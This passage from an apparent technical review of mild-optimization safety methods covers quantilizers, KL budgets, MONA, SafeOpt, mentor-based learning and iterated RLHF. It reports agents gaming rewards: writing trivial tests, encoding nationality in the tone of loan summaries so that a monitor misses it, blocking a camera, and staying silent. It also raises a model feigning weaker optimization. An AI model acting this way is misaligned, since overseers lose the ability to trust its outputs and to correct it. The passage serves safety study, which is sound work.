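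The guarantee concerns harm that the proxy may miss completely. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Let D(a) be the probability of a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of the remaining ones by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

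E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × E_D[c].

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy causes a disaster in one task per million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster in at most one task per 10,000. This holds even if the disastrous plans have the highest proxy scores, and the designer doesn't need to know which plans are disastrous.

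A divergence budget offers much less protection than a quantilizer. The quantilizer in this example has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base policy. A system that maximizes the proxy within the same budget can raise a disastrous plan's probability from one in a million to about 38 percent if that plan scores far above everything else. KL divergence is an average, so a budget can allow an enormous increase for one rare action, while a quantilizer caps the increase for every action separately. Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. Its density N·u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so best-of-100 multiplies expected harm by at most 100.

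Taylor also proved that no other method does better for a designer who knows only that the base policy's expected harm is at most k. Any policy P has some action a for which P(a)/D(a) is largest, with ratio t. The designer can't rule out that this action does all the harm, k/D(a) each time it is taken. The base policy's expected harm is then k, and P's is t × k. Keeping the worst case at or below k/q therefore requires a ratio of at most 1/q for every action. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score under that cap by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows until the total reaches 1.

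The proof only holds if c(a) is non-negative. Ryan Carey, another safety researcher, examined in 2019 what happens without that condition. Suppose half of a person's ordinary plans do 1,000 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, so the proof's bound of 1/q times the average is also zero. But if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful plans and loses 1,000 units on average. When hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. When hidden losses are small and bounded, a designer might as well maximize. Quantilizers suit the case in between, where the main danger is a rare, large harm and the base policy does little unmeasured good that selection could remove.

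### The price of the guarantee

A stronger quantilizer needs a proportionally safer base policy. The table shows how safe the base policy has to be to guarantee a disaster rate of at most 10⁻⁴.

| q | Harm multiplied by at most | Base disaster rate required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Confirming a disaster rate of 10⁻⁶ per task by trial alone, with 95 percent confidence, takes about three million tasks without a disaster, and confirming a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 30 billion.

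Long tasks make this worse if the agent quantilizes separately at each step. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and the base policy makes each of them 1 percent of the time, for a base disaster rate of 10⁻⁶. If the proxy ranks each of those choices highest, an agent with q = 0.01 makes all three every time, and the disaster is certain. In general, T separate choices can multiply expected harm by (1/q)^T. To keep that factor to 100 over ten steps, q must be about 0.63 at each step, which allows very little selection.

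The compounding disappears if each step's harm depends only on that step's choice. A designer can also avoid it by quantilizing once over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q however long the plan is. Gillen suggests that a planner could do this step by step, drawing each action from the distribution implied by quantilizing over complete plans, given the actions already chosen. The planner would need to estimate how each early choice affects the ranking of whole plans, which is much harder than ranking single actions.

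Yudkowsky raises the more basic objection that good long-run outcomes may be very rare under the base policy. A quantilizer can succeed at most 1/q times as often as its base policy, by the same argument that limits its harm. If skilled people would cure some disease in one attempt out of a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cure it in at most one attempt out of 10 million.

The safety of a quantilizer strong enough to succeed depends on the ratio of disasters to successes under its base policy. Suppose the base policy succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability d. Setting q = s is just strong enough to make success nearly certain, provided the proxy ranks the successes at the top. The probability of disaster is then at most d/s. With s = 0.01 and d = 10⁻⁶, that bound is one in 10,000. With s = 10⁻⁹ and the same d, it is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because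 a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilizing therefore works well for tasks that people sometimes do very well and far more rarely do disastrously. As a very rough guide, Gillen suggests that a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is about as capable as a one-in-1,000 person. That could be very useful, but it may not be enough for something nobody has come close to doing. Designers could split such a task into steps that people do manage now and then, but that would bring back the step-by-step compounding.

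Quantilizers also do better than satisficers on delegation, though they don't remove the problem. If the base policy builds a maximizer in one task out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in at most one out of 10,000. But engineers already hand a lot of work to optimizing software. If 2 percent of the base policy's plans hand work to an optimizer and those plans score highest, every plan in the top 1 percent does so. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximizer. His best guess at a remedy is to penalize plans that gain much more power than expected. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

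### Goldilocks' Law

It could still turn out that every level of optimization strong enough to be useful is too strong to be safe. Marklund and colleagues prove that this is not quite so, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their base policy picks at random among the best uninformed policies, so its expected true reward is the contemporary value V₀. The system then chooses the distribution P over policies that maximizes

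λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ base policy).

Here λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the system follows the base policy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy reward. By the theorem, however few bits of information the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected true reward above V₀. The only condition is that the base policy's options are not always equally good.

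The proof concerns values of λ close to zero. The proxy is η times the true reward plus independent random noise, with η small enough to keep the information within the limit. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the base policy's options. This rate is positive, so a little optimization pressure must help.

The theorem does not give the size of the gain, which can be tiny. Suppose the base policy chooses with equal probability between two policies that lead to different outcomes, with true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, so that V₀ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. If η is also 0.01, the expected reward initially rises by 0.0001 per unit of pressure, and no amount of pressure adds much more than 0.0001 in total. The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proxy in the proof has errors unrelated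 to the true reward, but the errors in a real designer's proxy may be related to it. Goldilocks' Law therefore rules out the claim that all optimization of a poor proxy is worthless, but gives little support to the claim that mild optimization can do most of what people want.

### Setting the strength from the quality of the proxy

Gillen proposes a system that would decide how hard to optimize by deriving q from evidence about how good the proxy is, rather than having someone pick q by hand. Taylor described a simple version in 2016. Suppose the proxy differs from the true value by at most k on average over the base policy's actions. By the same argument as before, it differs by at most k/q on average over the quantilizer's actions. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q, and the designer can choose the q that maximizes this guaranteed value.

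Suppose the proxy scores of the base policy's actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that doing nothing is worth 0.

| Average proxy error k | Best q | Guaranteed average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 1 | None (do nothing) | 0 |

A better proxy justifies stronger optimization, though no optimization is justified if the proxy is bad enough. When k is 0.01, setting q to 0.001 would be a serious mistake because the guarantee would fall to about −6.6.

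Gillen replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution over what the true utility function might be. The method relies on a generalization bound, which limits how badly the learned distribution predicts the true utility, on average, across ordinary situations. Designers can get this bound by testing the system on examples held back from training. The system then chooses the policy with the best worst case across all utility functions consistent with the bound. Noisy estimates make the worst case bad, so the system optimizes less in unfamiliar situations. Gillen's toy examples gave effective values of q from 0.63 down to 0.02, with stronger optimization when the proxy was more reliable. In some examples, the system avoided the highest-scoring policies, which an ordinary quantilizer always includes, because the estimates of their utility were too uncertain.

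Loose bounds make this cautious system weaker than it needs to be. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16 percent on the error of a network that classifies handwritten digits, whose actual error was about 1.8 percent. In the table above, overestimating the error tenfold moves the designer down a whole row. A more serious limitation is that people can only supply examples of outcomes they can judge, and a bound derived from those examples gives little information about situations absent from the training data. Gillen also worries that a trained system could pretend to optimize less hard than it does.

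### When the base policy is an imitation

A quantilizer or a divergence budget is only as trustworthy as its base policy. For language models, the base policy is a network trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show that a system can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. In the simplest case, a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator takes it on rare occasions. A system that copies the imitator exactly then has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the person.

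Their main theorem explains why new situations are especially dangerous. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis H, there is another, H′, that matches H until some unprecedented event occurs and then switches to pursuing the highest possible reward. Because the two make identical predictions before the event, no amount of earlier data can change their relative weight. If the program for H′ is Δ bits longer, the imitator still gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of H.

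A reward-seeking system can wait for the event and then act as H′ predicts, and its total divergence will be at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, H′ has about a millionth of H's weight, and the switch adds about 14 nats of divergence. Δ depends mainly on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, not on how long the new behaviour lasts. More training data helps only because the simplest events will already have occurred in it, and the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

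A quantilizer would be safer here than a system with a budget of 14 nats. If an ignorant imitator gives a bad plan a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises that probability to at most one in 10,000, while the 14-nat budget allows the other system to follow the plan every time. The designer's difficulty is that the base rate now includes everything the imitator can't rule out, not just what people would actually do.

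Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher chatting with a student, played by Mixtral, and the agent earned rewards when a second network rated the student's replies as positive. The agent's base policy was also Mixtral, and its total divergence from that policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent learned to say nothing, since the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With the 20-nat limit, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more of these empty exchanges into the conversation.

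Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added very little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time. A behaviour that the base model showed in one of every 22,000 conversations would use up about 10 nats, and the researchers doubt that real teachers in the training data ignored their students even that often. When chats were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, though the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

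The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent in the role of a teacher using a modest budget to lock in a simple, unhelpful behaviour, which was to stay silent. It does not show an agent causing a catastrophe. The theorem also assumes an ideal imitator that nobody could run.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If three plausible hypotheses put an action at 20, 10 and 0 percent, the imitator puts it at 0 percent. Its probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. A divergence budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the person, and a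 quantilizer's 1/q guarantee would carry over to the person.

Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that if you cube the probability that the imitator asks for help at each step, the sum over all steps is finite, so requests become rarer over time. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this, and after a million steps the imitator would still ask about once every 1,000 steps. Nobody yet knows how to run such an imitator efficiently. A group of models could approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

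### Aspirations instead of maxima

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) uses goals that don't require maximizing anything. The user names several quantities and a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set. For example, the goal could be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most 1 euro each, in which case buying an eleventh piece would not be an improvement.

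The agent works from a model of its environment with known probabilities. It first estimates which expected totals it could still reach after each action. At each step, it can then consider any action, as long as it balances that action with others. Suppose the agent tracks one quantity and aspires to an expected total of 5. Its preferred action leaves totals from 6 to 10 within reach, and another leaves totals from 0 to 4. It can aim for 6 after the first action and 4 after the second, and choose each with probability one-half. The target for the chosen action becomes its aspiration for the next step. Dima and colleagues prove that their procedure always fulfils an aspiration that is feasible at the start.

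Many policies fulfil the same aspiration, so the agent can choose among them based on safety. It could prefer actions close to a default policy, or avoid states from which it could throw the environment into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing these safety criteria too, and prefer a random choice weighted toward safer actions, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Even an agent that starts with a satisficer's goal of "at least this much" may later aim for totals below the maximum, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

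The guarantee covers only expected totals. An agent can fulfil the example aspiration by buying 20 pieces of fruit half the time and none the other half, unless it uses one of the optional criteria to reduce variation. Only the safety criteria, which are themselves proxies, address harm that the chosen quantities don't measure. When there is a single quantity, the procedure finds its range by computing the policies that maximize and minimize it, so the agent works out extreme plans even though it doesn't need to follow them. The proofs apply to finite environments in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, though early experiments suggest that a version that learns from experience can work for one quantity.

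### Limiting how far ahead a system optimizes

Another proposal leaves the system free to optimize hard but restricts what it optimizes for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose actions that maximize the current reward plus all expected future rewards. MONA trains it to maximize only

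current reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. It gains nothing in training from a clever sequence of steps that pays off in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings where an agent could cheat over several steps. They used the same rewards at each step for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, but ordinary reinforcement learning also gave earlier steps credit for later rewards.

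In one setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to 1 point each for valid, correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary learning, it wrote correct but overly simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the full problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better code across ten training runs.

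In another experiment, the same model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary learning, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, such as by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never detected this. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy but had no effect on MONA's, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

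This second result is good evidence about hidden cooperation between steps but weaker evidence about the monitor. The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model was inclined not to mention nationality before this training began.

The last setting was a simple grid where an agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the task once it detected a block in the hole. Agents that optimized far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both blocks in, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Longer horizons also made cheating more likely, but even with a lot of noise,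 some intermediate horizon gave good results without cheating.

The benefit depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who relies on a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning how the agent would get it.

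MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The approval score is also a proxy, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance and don't recommend it for current systems, but they think more capable ones may need it. Designers would then have to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm, but nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

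## The view that oversight can widen the validated region

In most of the arguments so far, the validated region is fixed before the system starts work, but people can extend it. If the tallest player the basketball coach has watched is 6 feet 8 inches, the coach can sign someone who is 6 feet 10, see how the season goes, and then decide whether to go taller. The coach would notice that very tall recruits were struggling long before signing anyone as tall as Robert Wadlow.

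Supporters of this view want AI systems to expand in the same way. A system would act where people have checked the proxy, gather evidence at the edge of that region, and then move a little further. The existing methods differ mainly in who checks the proxy and whether they check it before or after the system moves.

### Growing a safe set from a seed

The clearest guarantees come from work on tuning machines and medical treatments. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) describe SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best of many settings while avoiding unsafe ones. In one application, they used data from rats to study electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury. Some electrode settings help rehabilitation and others are painful, and nobody knows at the outset which are which.

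SafeOpt starts from a seed of one or more settings already known to be safe. It also needs a safety threshold h, the lowest acceptable score, and a smoothness constant L, the most the score can change when the setting moves by one unit. Measurements are noisy, so the algorithm fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each setting, the model gives a range that contains the true score with high probability.

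Let ℓ(x) be the bottom of that range for setting x. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ as safe if, for some x that it has already certified,

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The left side is the worst score x′ could have, which occurs if x is as bad as the data allow and the score falls as steeply as possible from x to x′.

Suppose a stimulator has a dial from 0 to 20, and both h and L are 1. The algorithm doesn't know the true scores, which change in a straight line between the following settings.

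| Setting | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True score | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The seed, setting 2, has a score of 2. Ignoring noise, that is 1 above the threshold, so SafeOpt certifies every setting within one unit, from 1 to 3. A test at 3 gives a score of 2.5 and extends the safe set to 4.5. A test at 4.5 gives 2.75 and extends it to 6.25. Each further test covers half of the remaining distance to 8, and the safe set stops growing there because the scores between 8 and 12 are below the threshold.

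The best setting SafeOpt can find is therefore 4, which scores 3, while the best overall is 20, which scores 5. Every setting from 12 to 20 is safe, but the algorithm can't establish this. A test at 7 can't certify 13 without also certifying the settings in between, which are closer to 7, and some of those are unsafe. A second seed at 15 would let SafeOpt explore that range, but someone would need to know from another source that 15 is safe. There is no way around an unsafe patch with only one dial, though there may be with several.

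Noise stops the growth slightly earlier. If the algorithm can only determine each score to within 0.2, the safe set ends at 7.6, where the score is 1.2 and no margin remains. Sui and colleagues point out that, under their smoothness assumption, no algorithm with the same precision could certify anything further from this seed. They therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting it could certify rather than the best setting overall.

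Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting that scores within ε of the best certifiable score. The designer chooses δ. The bound on the number of tests grows with the number of certifiable settings and with 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety constraints at once and proves that the safe set must grow after a finite number of tests unless no further growth is possible.

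Growth also requires testing settings that don't look very good. An algorithm that always tests the most promising certified setting may ignore a mediocre one at the boundary, even when testing it would let the algorithm certify its neighbours and reach a better area. SafeOpt avoids this by testing the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best and those that might expand the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applies a modified version of SafeOpt to the controller of a small flying robot, notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set.

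Most of the safety depends on the smoothness constant, L. Suppose the designers assume that L is 1, but the true score falls by 3 per unit beyond setting 5. The test at 4.5 still gives 2.75, so SafeOpt certifies 6.25, where the true score is now −1.25. This is extremal Goodhart again, because the change did not show up in the tests inside the safe set. A cautiously large L can prevent the safe set from growing at all. If the dial has only whole-number settings and L is 5, the seed's margin of 1 covers a distance of only 0.2, so the search never leaves the seed.

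Later methods replace this assumption with others. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) relies on the Gaussian process alone, without a separate constant, but the model must still correctly describe how scores at different settings are related. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids both the known constant and the risk of getting stuck by requiring a larger seed. When the safety constraint is linear, the seed only has to grow in proportion to the number of dials. This works well for simple constraints, but people have to do more of the checking before the search begins.

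SafeOpt shows that a validated region can grow with a proof of safety at every step. But the proof requires the measured score to be the true objective plus noise. That is roughly the case when the score is a patient's pain, which is close to what a doctor cares about, but it may not be the case for a reward model's score. Given a flawed proxy, SafeOpt would certify settings where the proxy is high, even if the proxy is wrong about them.

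### Asking for help

SafeOpt also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the conditions of the next, but a self-driving car can't return to the moment before a crash. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents whose mistakes can be permanent. Such an agent can't learn by trial and error alone, because it can't tell whether an untried action would be excellent or disastrous. They therefore give the agent a mentor, like a human doctor who supervises AI doctors.

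At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus its own. Ideally, both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero as T grows.

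To use an answer more than once, the agent needs some connection between situations. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. The researchers assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Reusing an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe as letting the mentor choose again. If L is 1 and the two situations are 0.001 apart, reusing the earlier action adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

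This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks questions ever more rarely, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. We can divide the range into 10,000 equal sections and flip a coin for each to decide which action is perfectly safe. With L equal to 1, the other action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the middle of the section, and the danger shrinks to zero at the edges.

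An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it takes the dangerous action about 450,000 times. Each of those actions carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of getting through to about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of two actions is produced by some policy in the class. For example, suppose each policy in the class brakes whenever the speed is above some cut-off. The class has VC dimension 1, because no such policy brakes at the lower of two speeds but not at the higher. In the coin-flip construction, the VC dimension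 equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of questions can both approach zero when the VC dimension is finite and situations are not too concentrated. Without the limit on concentration, an opponent could choose each situation exactly and keep placing it wherever the agent was still unsure of the cut-off. The limit is unnecessary if the class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension.

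Their algorithm has two parts. The first gives each candidate policy a weight, consults the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. This limits the number of mistakes. The second finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take, and asks for help if that situation is too far from the current one. This limits the harm from each mistake. Together they keep the agent out of the coin-flip trap, where mistakes did little harm but never stopped.

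### When mistakes are irreversible

An agent that accomplishes nothing can easily avoid catastrophe, so the 2024 paper closed with the question of whether an agent could also earn high rewards under the same conditions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, may take actions with permanent effects, and is never reset.

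Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between Heaven, where reward is high forever, and Hell, where it is low forever. Some earlier guarantees compare an agent with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing as well as possible, since no action there changes its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each run separately, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent falls further behind at every later step.

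The proof divides the agent's shortfall into two parts. One comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have reached, and the other from acting worse than the mentor in the situations it does reach. The agent never sees its rewards, which makes the first part look hard to control but also means that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how anyone defines a catastrophe. The earlier guarantee therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization, including definitions based on entering states that the mentor would have avoided. An agent that meets the guarantee under all these definitions has to end up in much the same states as the mentor. The theorem limits its total shortfall to T + 1 times its regret for avoiding catastrophe, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero.

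How quickly the agent becomes independent depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question is T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question over a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 1 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 percent | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10 percent | 10¹² |
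| 10 | 53 percent | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might need less help. The decline is slow because the agent has to cover the whole space with the mentor's answers, and the space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could help a great deal. Their algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

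The mentor must be available at any step, respond before the agent acts, and know what to do in situations the agent finds unfamiliar. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be reckless. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe.

More importantly for this dispute, both guarantees concern catching up with the mentor. An AI surgeon that matches a human surgeon and rarely needs help would be very valuable, but these theorems don't show how it could safely become much better. Plaut and colleagues describe one result that goes further, proved by Vanessa Kosoy in 2019. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can eventually approach the best possible reward. Like a quantilizer, this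 agent depends on someone who sometimes does very well and doesn't cause disasters. Kosoy's result also assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment.

### Iterated RLHF

Developers of language models use a looser procedure, iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes without a proof of safety. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe it as a loop:

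1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, and people choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices, often together with choices from earlier rounds.
3. They optimize a policy against the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.
4. They return to the first step with the new policy.

The reward model gives each response a score R. It predicts that people will prefer response A to response B with probability

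1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 percent. With a 2-point lead, it is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the choices people made. The scores are reliable only for responses somewhat like the ones people compared.

The reward model in the earlier example learned to reward length. If people compared answers of 100 to 300 words and optimization then produces answers of 800 words, the model's high scores for those answers are untested. In the next round, people compare long answers from the new policy, find many of them padded, and tend to choose the shorter of each pair. A reward model trained on both sets of choices can learn that the best length is somewhere in the middle.

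The new comparisons put the current policy's outputs back "in distribution", meaning that they resemble the reward model's training data. This lasts only until developers optimize again and the policy moves toward whatever the new reward model overrates, perhaps a confident tone. The latest comparisons may contain few examples of it, because they cover the policy's current outputs, while the next round of optimization depends on how the reward model scores outputs the policy might produce later.

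The validated region widens only if developers keep comparisons from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues retrain the reward model from the same initial network in each round. If developers use only the latest comparisons, the region moves with the policy instead of widening. In the example above, a reward model that had seen only long answers might learn that shorter is always better, and the next policy might answer every question in ten words. Combining all the comparisons avoids this, though training takes longer each round. Using an equal number from each round is faster but discards some of the comparisons.

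Developers can also combine the reward models themselves, either by averaging the scores from each round's model or by using the lowest. If they use the lowest score, a response that exploits a flaw in one model gains nothing unless the other models share the flaw.

The last choice is where to start each round of optimization. Starting from the latest policy preserves its progress but may also preserve bad behaviors, and it can move the reference point for the divergence penalty. Restarting from the original policy discards both the progress and the bad behaviors. Early outputs then resemble the first round's data more than the latest round's, which is another reason to keep the old comparisons.

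Wolf and colleagues ask whether iteration solves over-optimization, postpones it, or replaces one form with another. In their simulations, it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Among the methods with proofs, SafeOpt certifies a setting before testing it, and an agent with a mentor asks before acting. In iterated RLHF, the policy acts first and people check afterwards. This is fine when the mistake is a padded answer, but on a power grid a bad policy could cause a blackout before anyone checks it.

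### Strengthening the overseer

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, divides alignment into two problems, according to AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview with an alignment researcher. Overseers may be unable to tell whether an action is good, and even if they can, a system may do something catastrophic before they can correct it.

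Christiano's essay *Low Stakes Alignment* assumes that a small number of decisions cannot do serious damage, which rules out, for example, an AI that seizes resources before anyone can react. Developers can then keep collecting feedback on the system's current behavior and retraining it, and the bad decisions it makes in the meantime do little harm. The main remaining difficulty is constructing a good enough objective, which requires overseers who can judge what the system is doing. The assumption is false for many uses of AI, and Christiano offers the low-stakes case as an easier problem to solve first.

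People may be unable to judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. Christiano proposes iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them oversee more capable ones. At first the AI is weak enough for a person to train directly. As it approaches human ability, the person uses it as an assistant when judging the next version, which then helps to judge the one after it. Someone who can't check a 50,000-line program alone might manage with a hundred trusted assistants who each examine a part, look for dangerous operations and explain what they find.

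Christiano compares amplification to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search through many possible continuations finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training the network to imitate the search improves the network, which makes the next search stronger. In amplification, the person with assistants takes the place of the search. Amplification is the most direct answer to the argument that capability must outrun checking, because each gain in capability would also improve the checkers.

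In one version of this approach, the planner and the assistant that helps people evaluate its plans are parts of the same model and learn from the same data. With the assistant's help, people reward the planner for plans with good consequences and the assistant for accurate answers. If the planner can predict that a plan will harm someone, the assistant should in principle have access to the same knowledge. This prevents the planner from having much more information than the assistant, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will report everything relevant.

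Yudkowsky objects that a system made of well-intentioned parts can still be dangerous as a whole. Many people could each carry out a few steps of a powerful optimization algorithm without understanding it or being able to tell whether its results would be used for good or evil. Checking each assistant is therefore not enough to check what they produce together. The proposal also assumes that judging work is easier than producing it, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes. AlphaGo always had a reliable signal to learn from because the rules of Go determine who won, but overseers who judge complicated plans have no equivalent.

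### Learning which features are safe to push

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggests a way to move beyond human examples while keeping what made them good. He imagines an AI that learns to treat cancer by watching surgeons and is scored on how few cancerous cells remain. The AI could imitate the surgeons and cut out tumours with a scalpel. It could also use a laser, which works better, or dissolve the patient in acid, which removes every cancerous cell. Neither the laser nor the acid appears in the examples, and the acid scores highest.

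The AI can tell the laser from the acid by looking at other features that go with successful operations. Patients who had good operations tend to live for years afterwards and thank the surgeon. If the AI raises the score while keeping these features roughly as they were, the laser does well and the acid does terribly. Armstrong thinks this method would be easier to calibrate than a quantilizer, because designers would preserve a meaningful pattern instead of guessing at a suitable value of q.

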